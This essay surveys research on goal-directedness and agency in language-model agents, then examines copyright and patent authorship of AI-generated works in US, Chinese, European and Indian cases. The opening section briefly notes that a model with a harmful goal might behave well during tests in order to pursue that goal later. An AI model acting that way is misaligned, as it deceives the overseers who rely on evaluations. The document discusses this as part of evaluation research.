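*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it found its way through grids with walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves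 were towards the key. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the model had a second goal.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as the model's plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. After the model had reasoned, its activity contained less about the layout and more about the next move. Probes can help distinguish a model that ignores its goal from one that pursues it with a faulty map, but finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

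Such evidence is worth having despite its limits, because behavioural tests can mislead. A model with a harmful goal might behave well during a test because doing so helps it achieve the goal later. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that external constraints can also stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural tests also work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and several agents.

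### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general objection. They argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on such a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. But if a person feels the way with a stick, an observer can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
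- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables the observer includes.
- An agent has a goal. Yet an observer could credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but the rule itself never changes.

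The question of whether a system is an agent is incomplete until someone says which system and which effects they mean. An image model in use fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but the model together with its training can pass. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference, but some answers are still better than others. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, yet speed limits always refer to speed relative to the road. The purpose of the question often determines the frame. Someone who wants to know what a company's training methods will produce should include the training, while someone who wants to know whether a program will work around a blocked command should leave it out and test the program as it is. Once the frame is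 settled, an experiment can give a result that the observer didn't choose.

Some frames also let an observer predict more than others do. An observer could claim that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, but this adds nothing to what the observer could predict from knowing that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be chosen by their predictive power. That would exclude absurd goals, but it might not settle borderline cases such as the thermostat, where both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

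### Agency as a matter of degree

Many researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) collected the features that make an AI system more agentic according to existing definitions. These include pursuing complex goals without being told how to achieve them, planning, using tools such as web search, and needing less supervision from the user.

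Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, likewise rank systems by level on eight dimensions. They contrast GitHub Copilot, which follows a programmer's work and offers code as it changes, with a tool that analyses data only when a person starts it. Miehling and colleagues grade systems by how the systems choose actions, represent the results and adapt. On their scale, a thermostat cannot adapt, a language model adapts to its context, and a person can reconsider the whole approach.

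*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) connects such grades to Dennett's intentional stance. It scores language-model agents on five abilities, including using context, keeping track of past interactions and revising their approach during a session. Low scores are meant to indicate that the intentional stance will predict the agent's behaviour poorly.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a minimum standard for agency and treats anything above it as a matter of degree. To be an agent at all, a system must have some form of perception, intent, judgement of what matters, constraint and feedback. Beyond that, its agency grows with its ability to decide whether to act, and not only how. For example, a personal assistant might receive a warning from work, messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours, and have to decide which of them justifies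 an interruption. Ferreira presents no experiments, but identifies an ability that a test consisting only of assigned tasks would miss.

Supervision is easier to observe than goals, but it isn't a property of the system alone. When a programmer lets a coding agent run commands without asking, it counts as more agentic on Kapoor and colleagues' list, although its policy may not have changed. A thermostat can run for years without supervision and still fail the causal test. A Go program that only recommends moves is a tool by Karnofsky's distinction, because a person decides whether to play them, yet the goal of winning may predict its recommendations well. Supervision is also a poor measure of the user's share of an output, since a person can approve every step without choosing any of the output's features.

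## Prompts and authorship in the United States, 2022 to 2026

A person who uses an image model often does little more than approve or reject what it produces. Since 2022 the U.S. Copyright Office has had to decide whether such users are authors, and so far it has not accepted prompts alone as authorship. Two of its refusals led to lawsuits. One has ended, but the applicant in that case had named no human author for the picture.

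### A machine named as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a program called the Creativity Machine. In 2018 he applied to register one of its pictures, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the program as the only author and himself as the owner. The application described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

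In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human to have authored a work "in the first instance". Several parts of the Act make sense only for people, such as the rule that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind both lawsuits, argued that American law has accepted corporations as authors for more than a century. The phrase "in the first instance" allows corporate authorship, because a company can count as the author of what its human employees make. On 2 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the decision in place without endorsing it.

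The decision settles little for people who say they are the authors themselves. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the program. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains that the court didn't consider this argument because he had given it up in the Copyright Office proceedings. The court also declined to say how much AI a person can use and still be an author. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) describes a brief in which professors listed Thaler's design and training of the program among human contributions that had not been enough, although the appeals court had never weighed that contribution.

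### *Zarya of the Dawn*

By then the Office had ruled on a user's own claim. Kristina Kashtanova had registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without disclosing that its pictures came from the image model Midjourney. When the Office found out, it began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

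In 2023 the Office issued a narrower registration. It covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the pictures and arranged them with the text, but not the pictures themselves. The Office accepted that edits to individual pictures could also count as authorship. The registration fits the control criterion because Kashtanova decided which picture went beside which words and could have arranged them differently.

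One prompt in the U.S. Copyright Office's correspondence about the book asked for an elderly white woman named Raya, a hologram with curly hair, inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The Office later pointed out in court that the picture showed a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who wasn't elderly. The picture also included a viewing screen, whose design and contents the prompt hadn't specified. The screen is weak evidence that the user lacked control, because a longer prompt might have settled what it looked like. The woman's age is better evidence, because the user asked for an elderly woman and didn't get one.

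In March 2023 the Office published guidance for later applicants, in which it compared prompts to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the Office wrote, the technology decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

### The report of January 2025

The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public for comments on AI and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. The vast majority of those commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that nobody should own material generated wholly by AI, but they disagreed about output to which a person had contributed. In its January 2025 report, the Office concluded that, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology", prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of the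 output.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) describes the U.S. Copyright Office's main illustration. The prompt described a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and included instructions about lighting and style. The picture included all of this, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under its robe. The cat also had a human hand.

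The example shows that this prompt left a lot undecided, but it does not show that every prompt must. The user could have asked for a grey Persian cat and would probably have got one. The hand is stronger evidence for the general claim, because the user probably could not have known to rule it out.

Some commenters argued that users gain control by revising their prompts repeatedly. The Office replied that this was "re-rolling the dice". It wrote that the output reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" however many times the user tries (quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*). Other commenters pointed out that copyright protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, though he couldn't predict every splash, and photographs in which a wild animal happens to step into the frame. The Office answered that Pollock and the photographer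 were still mainly responsible for carrying out the idea and determining the expressive elements.

The contrast with Pollock is sound, but it depends on his ability to intervene as well as his control. He could see what he had painted and add to it. When a user revises a prompt and the model starts again from noise, the user may lose the parts of the picture that were already right.

The Copyright Office treats a user's own drawing differently from a prompt. For *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and gave an image model the drawing and a prompt. The Office could still see parts of the drawing in the output, including the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the placement of four leaves. It registered the picture after Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the model had added, such as the realistic three-dimensional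 lips and rosebuds and the shadows in the background.

The Office explained why a drawing can support a stronger claim by agreeing with a comment that a drawing leaves only a limited range of output that is "objectively foreseeable". This is the foreseeability criterion, although the same report says that the issue is the degree of control, not predictability. The Office didn't need that criterion to show control, because if Kashtanova had drawn one of the leaves further to the left, that leaf would presumably have moved in the output too.

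The report left open whether prompts might one day be enough for authorship. The Office wrote that "a different conclusion may be called for" if AI systems came to follow prompts so closely that they no longer filled in details the prompts left out.

### How Jason Allen made his picture

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image of women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage, won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. That September, Allen applied to the Copyright Office to register the image, naming himself as its sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office knew he had used Midjourney because the prize had attracted national news coverage.

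Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He picked one, used the "variations" feature to get four more with a similar style and composition, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program.

The examiner asked to see the prompts, but Allen refused and compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick. He described only the kinds of instruction they contained, such as subject, tone, composition, style and use of colour. He was more specific in his lawsuit, where, according to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he said he had prompted for the Victorian dresses and the opera, a space helmet on each performer, an audience, and a window with a view of the outside world.

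Allen's refusal to give the Copyright Office his final prompt may matter more than any of the legal arguments. The Office could not compare the prompt with the picture, so it couldn't tell which features he had asked for. A court that reviews an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency had before it.

The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes to the picture if he excluded what Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office rejected his application and two requests to reconsider. He sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Both sides have since asked the judge to decide *Allen v. Perlmutter* without a trial.

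### Prompts as ideas

In January 2026 the government argued that Allen's prompts were only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. It relied on cases about people who commission work. In a 1989 case, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. In a 1990 case, a builder gave a draughtsman a small sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The courts held that neither was an author of the result. The government said the man who directed a printer in specific detail to make his map was different, because the printer had only to carry out his instructions mechanically.

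The builder's case is consistent with *Rose Enigma*. The builder's sketch didn't make him an author of the detailed drawings that someone else produced from it, and Kashtanova's drawing didn't give her copyright in the lips and shadows that the AI model generated.

Mei (2024), in *Prompting the E-Brushes*, rejects the comparison between prompting a machine and commissioning an artist. The comparison is awkward because the author of a commissioned painting is the painter, not the client, whereas the law doesn't recognise a machine as an author. This doesn't make Allen the author by default. Most of the form of Chapman Kelley's garden in Chicago came from nature, which can't be an author either, and the court didn't recognise anyone as the garden's author.

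The government also used Midjourney's own instructions to users. Midjourney recommended short, simple prompts and warned that anything the user left out would be "randomized", and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. This is strong evidence about the version Allen used, since a user who asked to leave something out was more likely to get it than one who didn't mention it.

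The government argued that the number of attempts Allen made did not help him, because copyright does not reward effort, and that needing hundreds of attempts showed how little each prompt controlled. The first point is settled law, but the second needs more support. A novelist may also rewrite a chapter many times, and nobody treats the discarded drafts as a sign that someone else wrote it. However, a novelist can keep every good sentence from the previous draft.

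### Photographers and luck

When Allen filed his motion in August 2025, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* noted that he compared Midjourney to a camera. He argued that when the U.S. Supreme Court considered a photograph of Oscar Wilde, it looked for the photographer's creative choices and did not count the use of a camera against the photographer. He added that photographers often depend on chance, yet courts have never refused them copyright for lack of "sufficient control" over the specific results. He also relied on a 1991 Supreme Court decision about telephone directories, which requires only a very small amount of creativity for copyright.

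The government replied that the picture's creative features weren't Allen's, and that it had never called the picture uncreative. That distinction is right, because a painting may be highly creative without owing anything to a gallery visitor who admires it. Allen's evidence that the standard for creativity is low therefore doesn't help him until he shows which features came from him.

The two sides also disagreed about a 2013 case, *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, which concerned a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback in front of a church. The photographer had a copyright in the picture, and Allen cited the case to show that copyright can protect a lucky picture. The government answered that the case didn't involve a fortunate moment, and that the court had found many features of the photograph unprotected, including the pose, the clothes and the church under a blue sky.

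Allen could gain only so much from being treated like a photographer, because a court would still have to separate his choices from everything else in the picture. But the comparison also exposes an inconsistency in how American law treats cameras and image generators. Since Judge Learned Hand's opinion in 1921, courts have asked very little of photographers. A tourist who points a phone at a monument normally gets a copyright, even if they thought about the picture for only a second, far less than Allen did over hundreds of prompts.

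The tourist does have one advantage, because stepping to the left always moves the monument in the frame, and the tourist can see this on the screen before taking the picture. Asking Midjourney for a figure on the left might not have put one there. Mondaq's *Dr Thaler Is Right in Part* argues that skilled users such as Allen can match or exceed a photographer's creative control. That could be true of some users, but somebody would have to show it from their prompts and pictures, and Allen didn't let the Office do that.

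### Lee's bare minimum

Scholars disagree widely. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024) notes that some regard AI as an ordinary tool like Photoshop, while others would make the AI itself an author. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, wants courts to require much less of users than the Copyright Office does.

Lee, in *Prompting Progress*, a 2024 article, argues that an author needs to contribute only minimal creativity in originating the work. Selecting or arranging elements can be enough, even if nobody owns the elements. Many pictures made with prompts would pass this test, but works a machine generated entirely on its own would not. Lee finds no basis in the Constitution or the Copyright Act for requiring authors to control the result, predict it or avoid randomness. The same clause of the Constitution covers inventors, who face no such requirements,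 and Lee thinks applying the requirements consistently would deny copyright to many photographs.

Lee is right that authors don't have to predict their results, and the Office now agrees. Selection is the harder part of the proposal. Copyright in a selection normally protects only the selection, as in *Zarya of the Dawn*, where Kashtanova received no rights in the separate pictures. When someone chooses one picture from a grid of four, it is difficult to say what a copyright in that choice would cover apart from the picture itself. Lee's test might therefore show that Allen contributed something without showing that he should own the dresses, the faces and the light.

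In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee also warns that the Office's view sharply reduces copyright in computer programs, because people increasingly describe a program in ordinary language and have AI write the code. This could be a serious loss for software companies. It is a reason for Congress to consider changing the law, but it doesn't show that the people who typed the descriptions wrote the code.

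### Twelve owl pitchers

The government's clearest evidence came from Midjourney's instructions, which showed twelve pictures for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green ceramic glaze). Every picture showed a green, owl-shaped pitcher, but the exact shape, shade of green and eye colour varied widely. The government argued that if one prompt gives such different results, the person who typed it can't be responsible for how they look.

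This is a good argument about the features that varied, because the words were the same each time and something else must have produced the differences. But variation doesn't always show a lack of control. If Pollock had tried to paint the same canvas twelve times, he would have made twelve different paintings and controlled much of each.

Similar pictures wouldn't prove that the user controlled the result either. If the prompt "a wedding cake" produced a white, tiered cake twelve times in a row, the tiers would still come from the model's defaults, not from the user. Comparing repeated runs can therefore understate or overstate the user's contribution.

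The comparison with re-rolling dice has a similar weakness. Someone who can't control any single throw of a fair die can still choose to get a four by throwing until one comes up. Allen said the picture he accepted was similar to what he had intended, so he may have been searching for particular features.

How well this method works depends on how many features the user wants to control. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the pictures for one prompt differ in three features, each with four equally likely versions, and that the user wants one exact combination. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so the right one would turn up about 39 times among the 2,496 pictures in Allen's 624 grids. With ten such features, there are 4^10, or about a million, combinations, and the chance of finding the right one among 2,496 pictures is only about 1 in 420.

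A patient user can therefore get a few chosen features by trying again, and the Office was wrong to suggest that repetition adds no control. But a crowded opera scene has far more than ten features that could have varied. Allen can't have searched for most of them, and he adopted the ones he didn't search for. He argued that adoption was enough, citing Judge Frank's remark about the engraver and the thunder, though he conceded that picking up a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

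### Would a fixed seed change the answer?

The owl pitchers differed partly because each began from different noise. With the same seed, the prompt would normally have produced the same pitcher all twelve times, and the government could not have used the pictures as an illustration. But the user would still have chosen no more of the owl's features, because repeating a result doesn't give anyone control over it.

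A fixed seed also lets a user test how much control a prompt gives. The user can keep the seed, add "with yellow eyes" to the prompt and compare the two pictures. If the eyes turn yellow and little else changes, the user has some control over the eyes. If the owl also gets a longer neck and a different handle, the added words have affected those features without letting the user direct them. This test is better than the government's because it changes the prompt and keeps the noise the same.

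Keeping the same seed could also help a user make a picture. By trying many small changes with it, the user can learn how a model responds, much as a photographer learns what a wider aperture does. Mondaq describes skilled prompters as adjusting seed values for similar reasons. Allen told the Office that he had used some of Midjourney's optional settings but didn't specify which, so it isn't clear whether he worked this way.

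### Models that edit step by step

The government limited its argument to the technology Allen had used. In a footnote, it excluded models released in early 2025, which let a user change a picture through a series of requests in plain English. It said nothing in the record indicated that Midjourney had used Allen's earlier prompts when it responded to the last one. Each time, he could only take the whole picture or start over.

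That description slightly understates what he could do, because the variations feature let him keep the general style and composition of a picture he liked. But he couldn't tell it to keep the stage and change one dress. It gave him four new versions, and he had to hope one differed in the right way.

With a newer model, a user can ask for a red dress, look at the result and then ask for the singer to face the audience. If everything else stays the same, the user meets the intervention criterion in a way that Allen did not, and each request adds a feature that the user chose. The government had good reason to keep these models out of the case, because its argument that repeated prompting only produces another random result would be much weaker for them. They also come closer to the future systems that the Office's report allowed for.

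Editing step by step doesn't settle authorship by itself. A user who makes two requests has still left nearly everything to the model, and "make the dress red" is an idea that many different pictures could express. The Little Prince would have needed to specify much more about his sheep to share authorship of the drawing. A user who makes fifty precise changes may have specified enough, though there is no set number.

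### Waiting for a ruling

Allen filed his last reply on 27 February 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as still pending on 28 May, and no report of a ruling had appeared by August.

A ruling in Allen's case might not settle the main question. The government argues that the court should defer to the Office's findings and need only decide whether the refusal was reasonable. The judge could uphold the refusal solely because Allen declined to exclude the material Midjourney generated. Even if Allen wins, the government says, the court can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider. Users who are willing to exclude such material can already register the rest of their work, and by January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

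*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a newer legal dispute that may test the question with fewer prompts. It concerns Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick, which its creator made using seven prompts in an AI image generator. Under the Office's reasoning, seven prompts don't necessarily make a weaker claim to authorship than 624, because a few requests that each changed one chosen feature could give a user more control than hundreds that each produced a new picture.

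## Authorship in China, Europe and India, and inventorship in patent law, 2018 to 2026

The U.S. Copyright Office doesn't accept prompts alone as authorship, but in November 2023 a Chinese court held that a user was an author because they chose the prompts and settings.

### Li's portrait

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) concerned a portrait of a woman in evening light that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Li posted it online as "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze", and Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem. Li sued and gave the court a video of the whole image-making process being repeated.

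Li had chosen a version of the model for realistic Asian faces and an add-on for traditional Chinese dress. The prompt named features such as dreamy black eyes, reddish-brown plaits, golden-hour light and film grain. Li made four pictures:

1. The first used the seed 2692150200, 33 steps and a value of 9 for how closely the program should follow the prompt.
2. For the second, Li set the influence of the add-on to 0.75.
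3. For the third, Li changed the seed to 2692150199.
4. For the fourth, which Liu later used, Li kept these settings and added words such as "shy" and "cool pose" and a request that the woman look at the camera.

The judges found that Li had contributed intellectual input by deciding how to present the woman, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters, and selecting the picture that met Li's expectations. They accepted that the model had basically drawn the lines and colours, but held that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and was therefore the author. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, a tenth of what Li had asked for.

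Some of these choices gave Li much more control than others. A user can ask for plaits and expect to get them, but nobody can predict how a particular seed will change a face. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024) reports that Li selected and ordered over 150 prompts. Only about 35 described what Li wanted. The rest listed things to avoid, such as bad hands, and Li had copied all but eight of those from an online forum.

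The change from the third picture to the fourth is the best evidence of control, because Li kept the same seed and changed only the prompt. A judge could have checked whether the woman turned towards the camera and what else changed. Li also altered individual prompts and settings at the trial, but the judges concluded only that different users would get different pictures. That shows that the output depended on what Li did, but not that Li controlled it, since the result of throwing a die also depends on the throw.

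The judges compared Li with a client who commissions a painting. The painter is normally the author, because the painter has a will and puts personal choices into the work. The model has no free will and is not a legal person, so the judges concluded that it could not be the author and that Li had used it as a tool. They also ruled out the model's designers as authors, since they had made the tool but had not planned this picture.

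As with Chapman Kelley's garden, the lack of another possible author doesn't show that the picture's features came from Li. The Beijing Internet Court's general rule gave it a better reason for attributing the picture to Li. Under that rule, the more specific and distinctive a user's description of a picture's elements and composition is, the more the picture reflects the user.

### Records of the process

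A court in Changshu also protected a picture made with the image model Midjourney. According to the National Law Review, the judges first logged in to Midjourney in court and reviewed how the user, Lin, had changed the prompts. Lin had also edited the picture with other software.

In March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright protection to a designer named Feng, who had used Midjourney to generate pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies. Feng had posted the pictures with the prompt, hoping to interest manufacturers. After talks with Feng failed, the defendants used the prompt to generate similar designs, modified them and sold the chairs. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that the judge asked for the creative process to be repeated, and that the same prompt produced a completely different picture.

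According to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the court took these differences as a sign that the pictures lacked Feng's own expression. It wanted records made during the process showing that Feng had refined the prompt, adjusted settings or modified the first results.

The differences between Feng's pictures, like those among Midjourney's owl pitchers, are weak evidence about the features the prompt named, such as the butterfly shape and the jelly-like texture. Li could repeat the portrait mainly because Stable Diffusion let Li enter the same seed. Feng's larger problem was making no further changes to the pictures, so the short prompt was the only evidence of creative choice.

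The Beijing Internet Court also asked for records in a case about a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that the creator, Zhou, had no record of the original process and tried to recreate it during the lawsuit, using a software function that writes a description of a finished picture. The court rejected this because the description wasn't the original prompt. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the judges found the simulations neither consistent with nor comparable to the original process. Zhou lost both the case and the appeal.

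Judge Wang Yanjie said that prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of what the user selected and modified would help as evidence, and advised creators to keep detailed records as they work. The Beijing court's two decisions are easy to reconcile because, although Li's video was also a reconstruction, Li had the original prompts, settings and seed. A full record can still show that the user controlled very little, for instance if it contains hundreds of unrelated attempts.

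In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered whether a user can hold copyright in the prompts themselves. The plaintiff wrote six sets of prompts for Midjourney, including one for an aquamarine jellyfish in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, on papyrus and in a gold-inlaid frame. The defendant reused them to make similar pictures. Sookman (2026) reports in *Copyright in AI Prompts* that the court held the prompts merely listed conventional styles, materials and layouts without grammatical or logical connections. The court added that a prompt with more creative expression could qualify for copyright, but that hours spent rearranging common style words would not make a prompt qualify.

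A prompt's literary quality is a poor guide to how much of the picture the user determined. An exact list of positions and colours might not be creative enough for copyright protection but still determine much of the picture, while a fine poem might determine very little of it.

Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese law has changed. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a shift from accepting a person's basic selection and direction to requiring substantial control that the person can prove. Technology's Legal Edge argues that the courts have applied one principle throughout to differing facts. The second view fits most of these cases, though Feng might have done better under the generous language of *Li v. Liu*. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 but left open whether AI output can have copyright, according to MLex's *China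 top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

### Free and creative choices in Europe

European Union law uses a test that the EU's Court of Justice applied to portrait photographs in *Painer* in 2011. Eva-Maria Painer, an Austrian photographer, had taken portraits of Natascha Kampusch before the girl was kidnapped. When Kampusch escaped in 2006, newspapers published the portraits without Painer's permission. The newspapers argued that a realistic portrait leaves little room for creativity.

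The Court held that copyright protects a photograph if it is the author's own intellectual creation and expresses the author's free and creative choices. A choice isn't free if technical needs or rules dictate it. The judges listed choices at three stages. Before taking a portrait, the photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting. While taking it, they can choose the framing, angle and atmosphere. Afterwards, they can choose a developing technique or use software. The American decision on Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde had credited only choices from the first stage.

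In their 2021 article *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, the Dutch-based legal scholars Bernt Hugenholtz and João Pedro Quintais apply this test to AI. They ask whether the output is literary, scientific or artistic, whether human intellectual effort went into it, whether a person made creative choices, and whether the output expresses those choices. A person can make them during conception, execution or redaction, which covers selecting, editing and finishing.

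The last question seems to exclude models whose workings nobody can follow. Hugenholtz and Quintais answer that an author needs only a general conception of the work beforehand. Unexpected features don't break the link between author and output if they fit the author's general intention. This is a loose version of the foreseeability criterion, because the user must foresee the kind of work but not its details.

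The U.S. Copyright Office's example of a cat in a robe shows how the test might work. If the user has made enough creative choices, a cat of an unexpected breed is still within the user's general intention. The cat's human hand probably isn't, though the user could deliberately keep it when editing. The test helps much less with the prompt "a wedding cake". Tiers are certainly within the intention, but the three words contain hardly any creative choice that the cake could express.

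The test also leaves open what the author can stop others from copying. In its 2009 *Infopaq* decision, the Court of Justice held that copying part of a work infringes copyright only if that part expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Someone who copied only the cat's unplanned face could argue that it doesn't express the user's choices. A court would then have to consider the picture's features separately, even if it had accepted the user as the author of the whole.

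European judges have had few cases so far. In January 2023 Italy's Supreme Court considered a digital flower that an artist had made with fractal-generating software and that the broadcaster RAI had used as scenery for a song festival. The judges said that using software does not rule out creativity, but that a court may have to determine how much of the creative work the program did in the artist's place.

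In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague rejected a copyright claim to a picture generated by the image model DALL-E. A law firm had put the picture on its website. The claimant said he had asked DALL-E for two people signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only their hands showing. The court held that the picture was not a work because no natural person had created it, and that the prompt was at most an idea. The claimant's only evidence that the picture came from his prompt was his own statement, so the case was a poor test of how a court would treat a well-documented set of prompts.

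In February 2026, a local court in Munich refused copyright in three AI-generated logos. It accepted that prompts could in principle give a user enough creative influence over the output, but found that this user had left the design decisions to the software. Neither the Prague nor the Munich decision binds courts elsewhere in Europe, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided whether someone who prompts an AI can be the author of its output.

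### India and the person who causes the work

Copyright normally arises automatically, so most countries have no office for registering it. India does, and in 2022 Stephen Thaler applied there to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system DABUS as the author, although his American application for the same picture had named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine.

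Since 1994 Indian law has had a rule for computer-generated works, similar to Britain's section 9(3), that makes the author "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause and he was only an earlier one. He had trained it on his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and written short descriptions linking the pictures to the words. DABUS then varied its internal activity, reinforced some of the resulting patterns and turned one into a picture, without a prompt. Thaler said that naming him as the author would credit him with a picture he might not have had the skill to make.

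In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), the registrar, Unnat Pandit, found the picture original because nobody had shown that it was a copy and it was at least minimally creative. He treated the output's originality as a separate question from who its author is. British lawyers have struggled to explain how a work with no human author can show its author's personal touch, and Pandit's approach largely avoids the problem.

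Pandit held that DABUS could not be an author because it is not a person in law, and that Thaler had caused the picture. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", he wrote. In support, he cited an American film case that repeats "effective cause", Judge Brett's phrase about the photograph of the Australian cricketers. But Brett was looking for the person who had positioned the players, and Thaler had arranged nothing in this picture.

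The Indian Copyright Office said that owning or building a system is not enough, and that a person's acts must have a sufficient link to the particular work. Pandit found that link in Thaler's photographs, texts and settings, and in his starting the process. However, the same training could have produced many other pictures, so it doesn't explain why this one looks as it does. Thaler meets the Indian rule on causing a work much more easily than the control criterion.

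Pandit offered to let Thaler correct the application by naming himself as the author. Thaler refused to do so unconditionally, and the application failed on 31 August. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the court asked the Registrar to respond to Thaler's appeal in November and listed the next hearing for March 2027.

### What an inventor has to conceive

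Thaler has also asked patent offices to name DABUS as an inventor. Patent law protects inventions rather than expression, and American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. The standard definition of conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

The federal appeals court for patents applied this definition in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* in 1994. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had thought of using AZT, an old cancer compound, against HIV. They could not test it on the live virus in human cells, so they sent samples to the National Institutes of Health, a government research agency, where two scientists found that it worked. Barr Laboratories, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the two were joint inventors and should have been named on Burroughs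 Wellcome's patents.

The court disagreed about five of the six patents. Burroughs Wellcome had drafted a patent application before it received the results, and the draft set out the compound, the disease, and how to prepare and give the drug. The judges held that conception can be complete before an inventor knows that the invention will work. The idea must be clear enough for a person with ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research. The sixth patent covered using the drug to raise the number of a patient's immune cells. The draft did not mention that use, so the court sent the question about that patent back to the trial judge.

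An inventor must therefore know what the invention is, but can be wrong about whether it will work. Copyright law requires less knowledge of the result from a photographer who leaves a camera on a timer. A chemist who similarly starts an automatic search without knowing which compound it will produce has not yet conceived the compound.

In some fields, conception can come only after an experiment. The same appeals court held in 1991 that scientists had not conceived a gene until they had isolated it, because before that they knew only what it did. A researcher can also conceive an invention by recognising an accident. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a gas cylinder and found a white solid that he hadn't tried to make. He received the patent on the substance, which became Teflon. This resembles adoption, though Plunkett had to work out what the substance was and what it could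 do.

### DABUS as an inventor

In 2018 Thaler began filing patent applications for a lamp that flashes in an attention-getting pattern and a food container with a fractal surface. He said that DABUS, not he, had invented both. The European Patent Office's board of appeal rejected this claim in 2021, the American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023. All three held that an inventor under their laws must be a person. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year.

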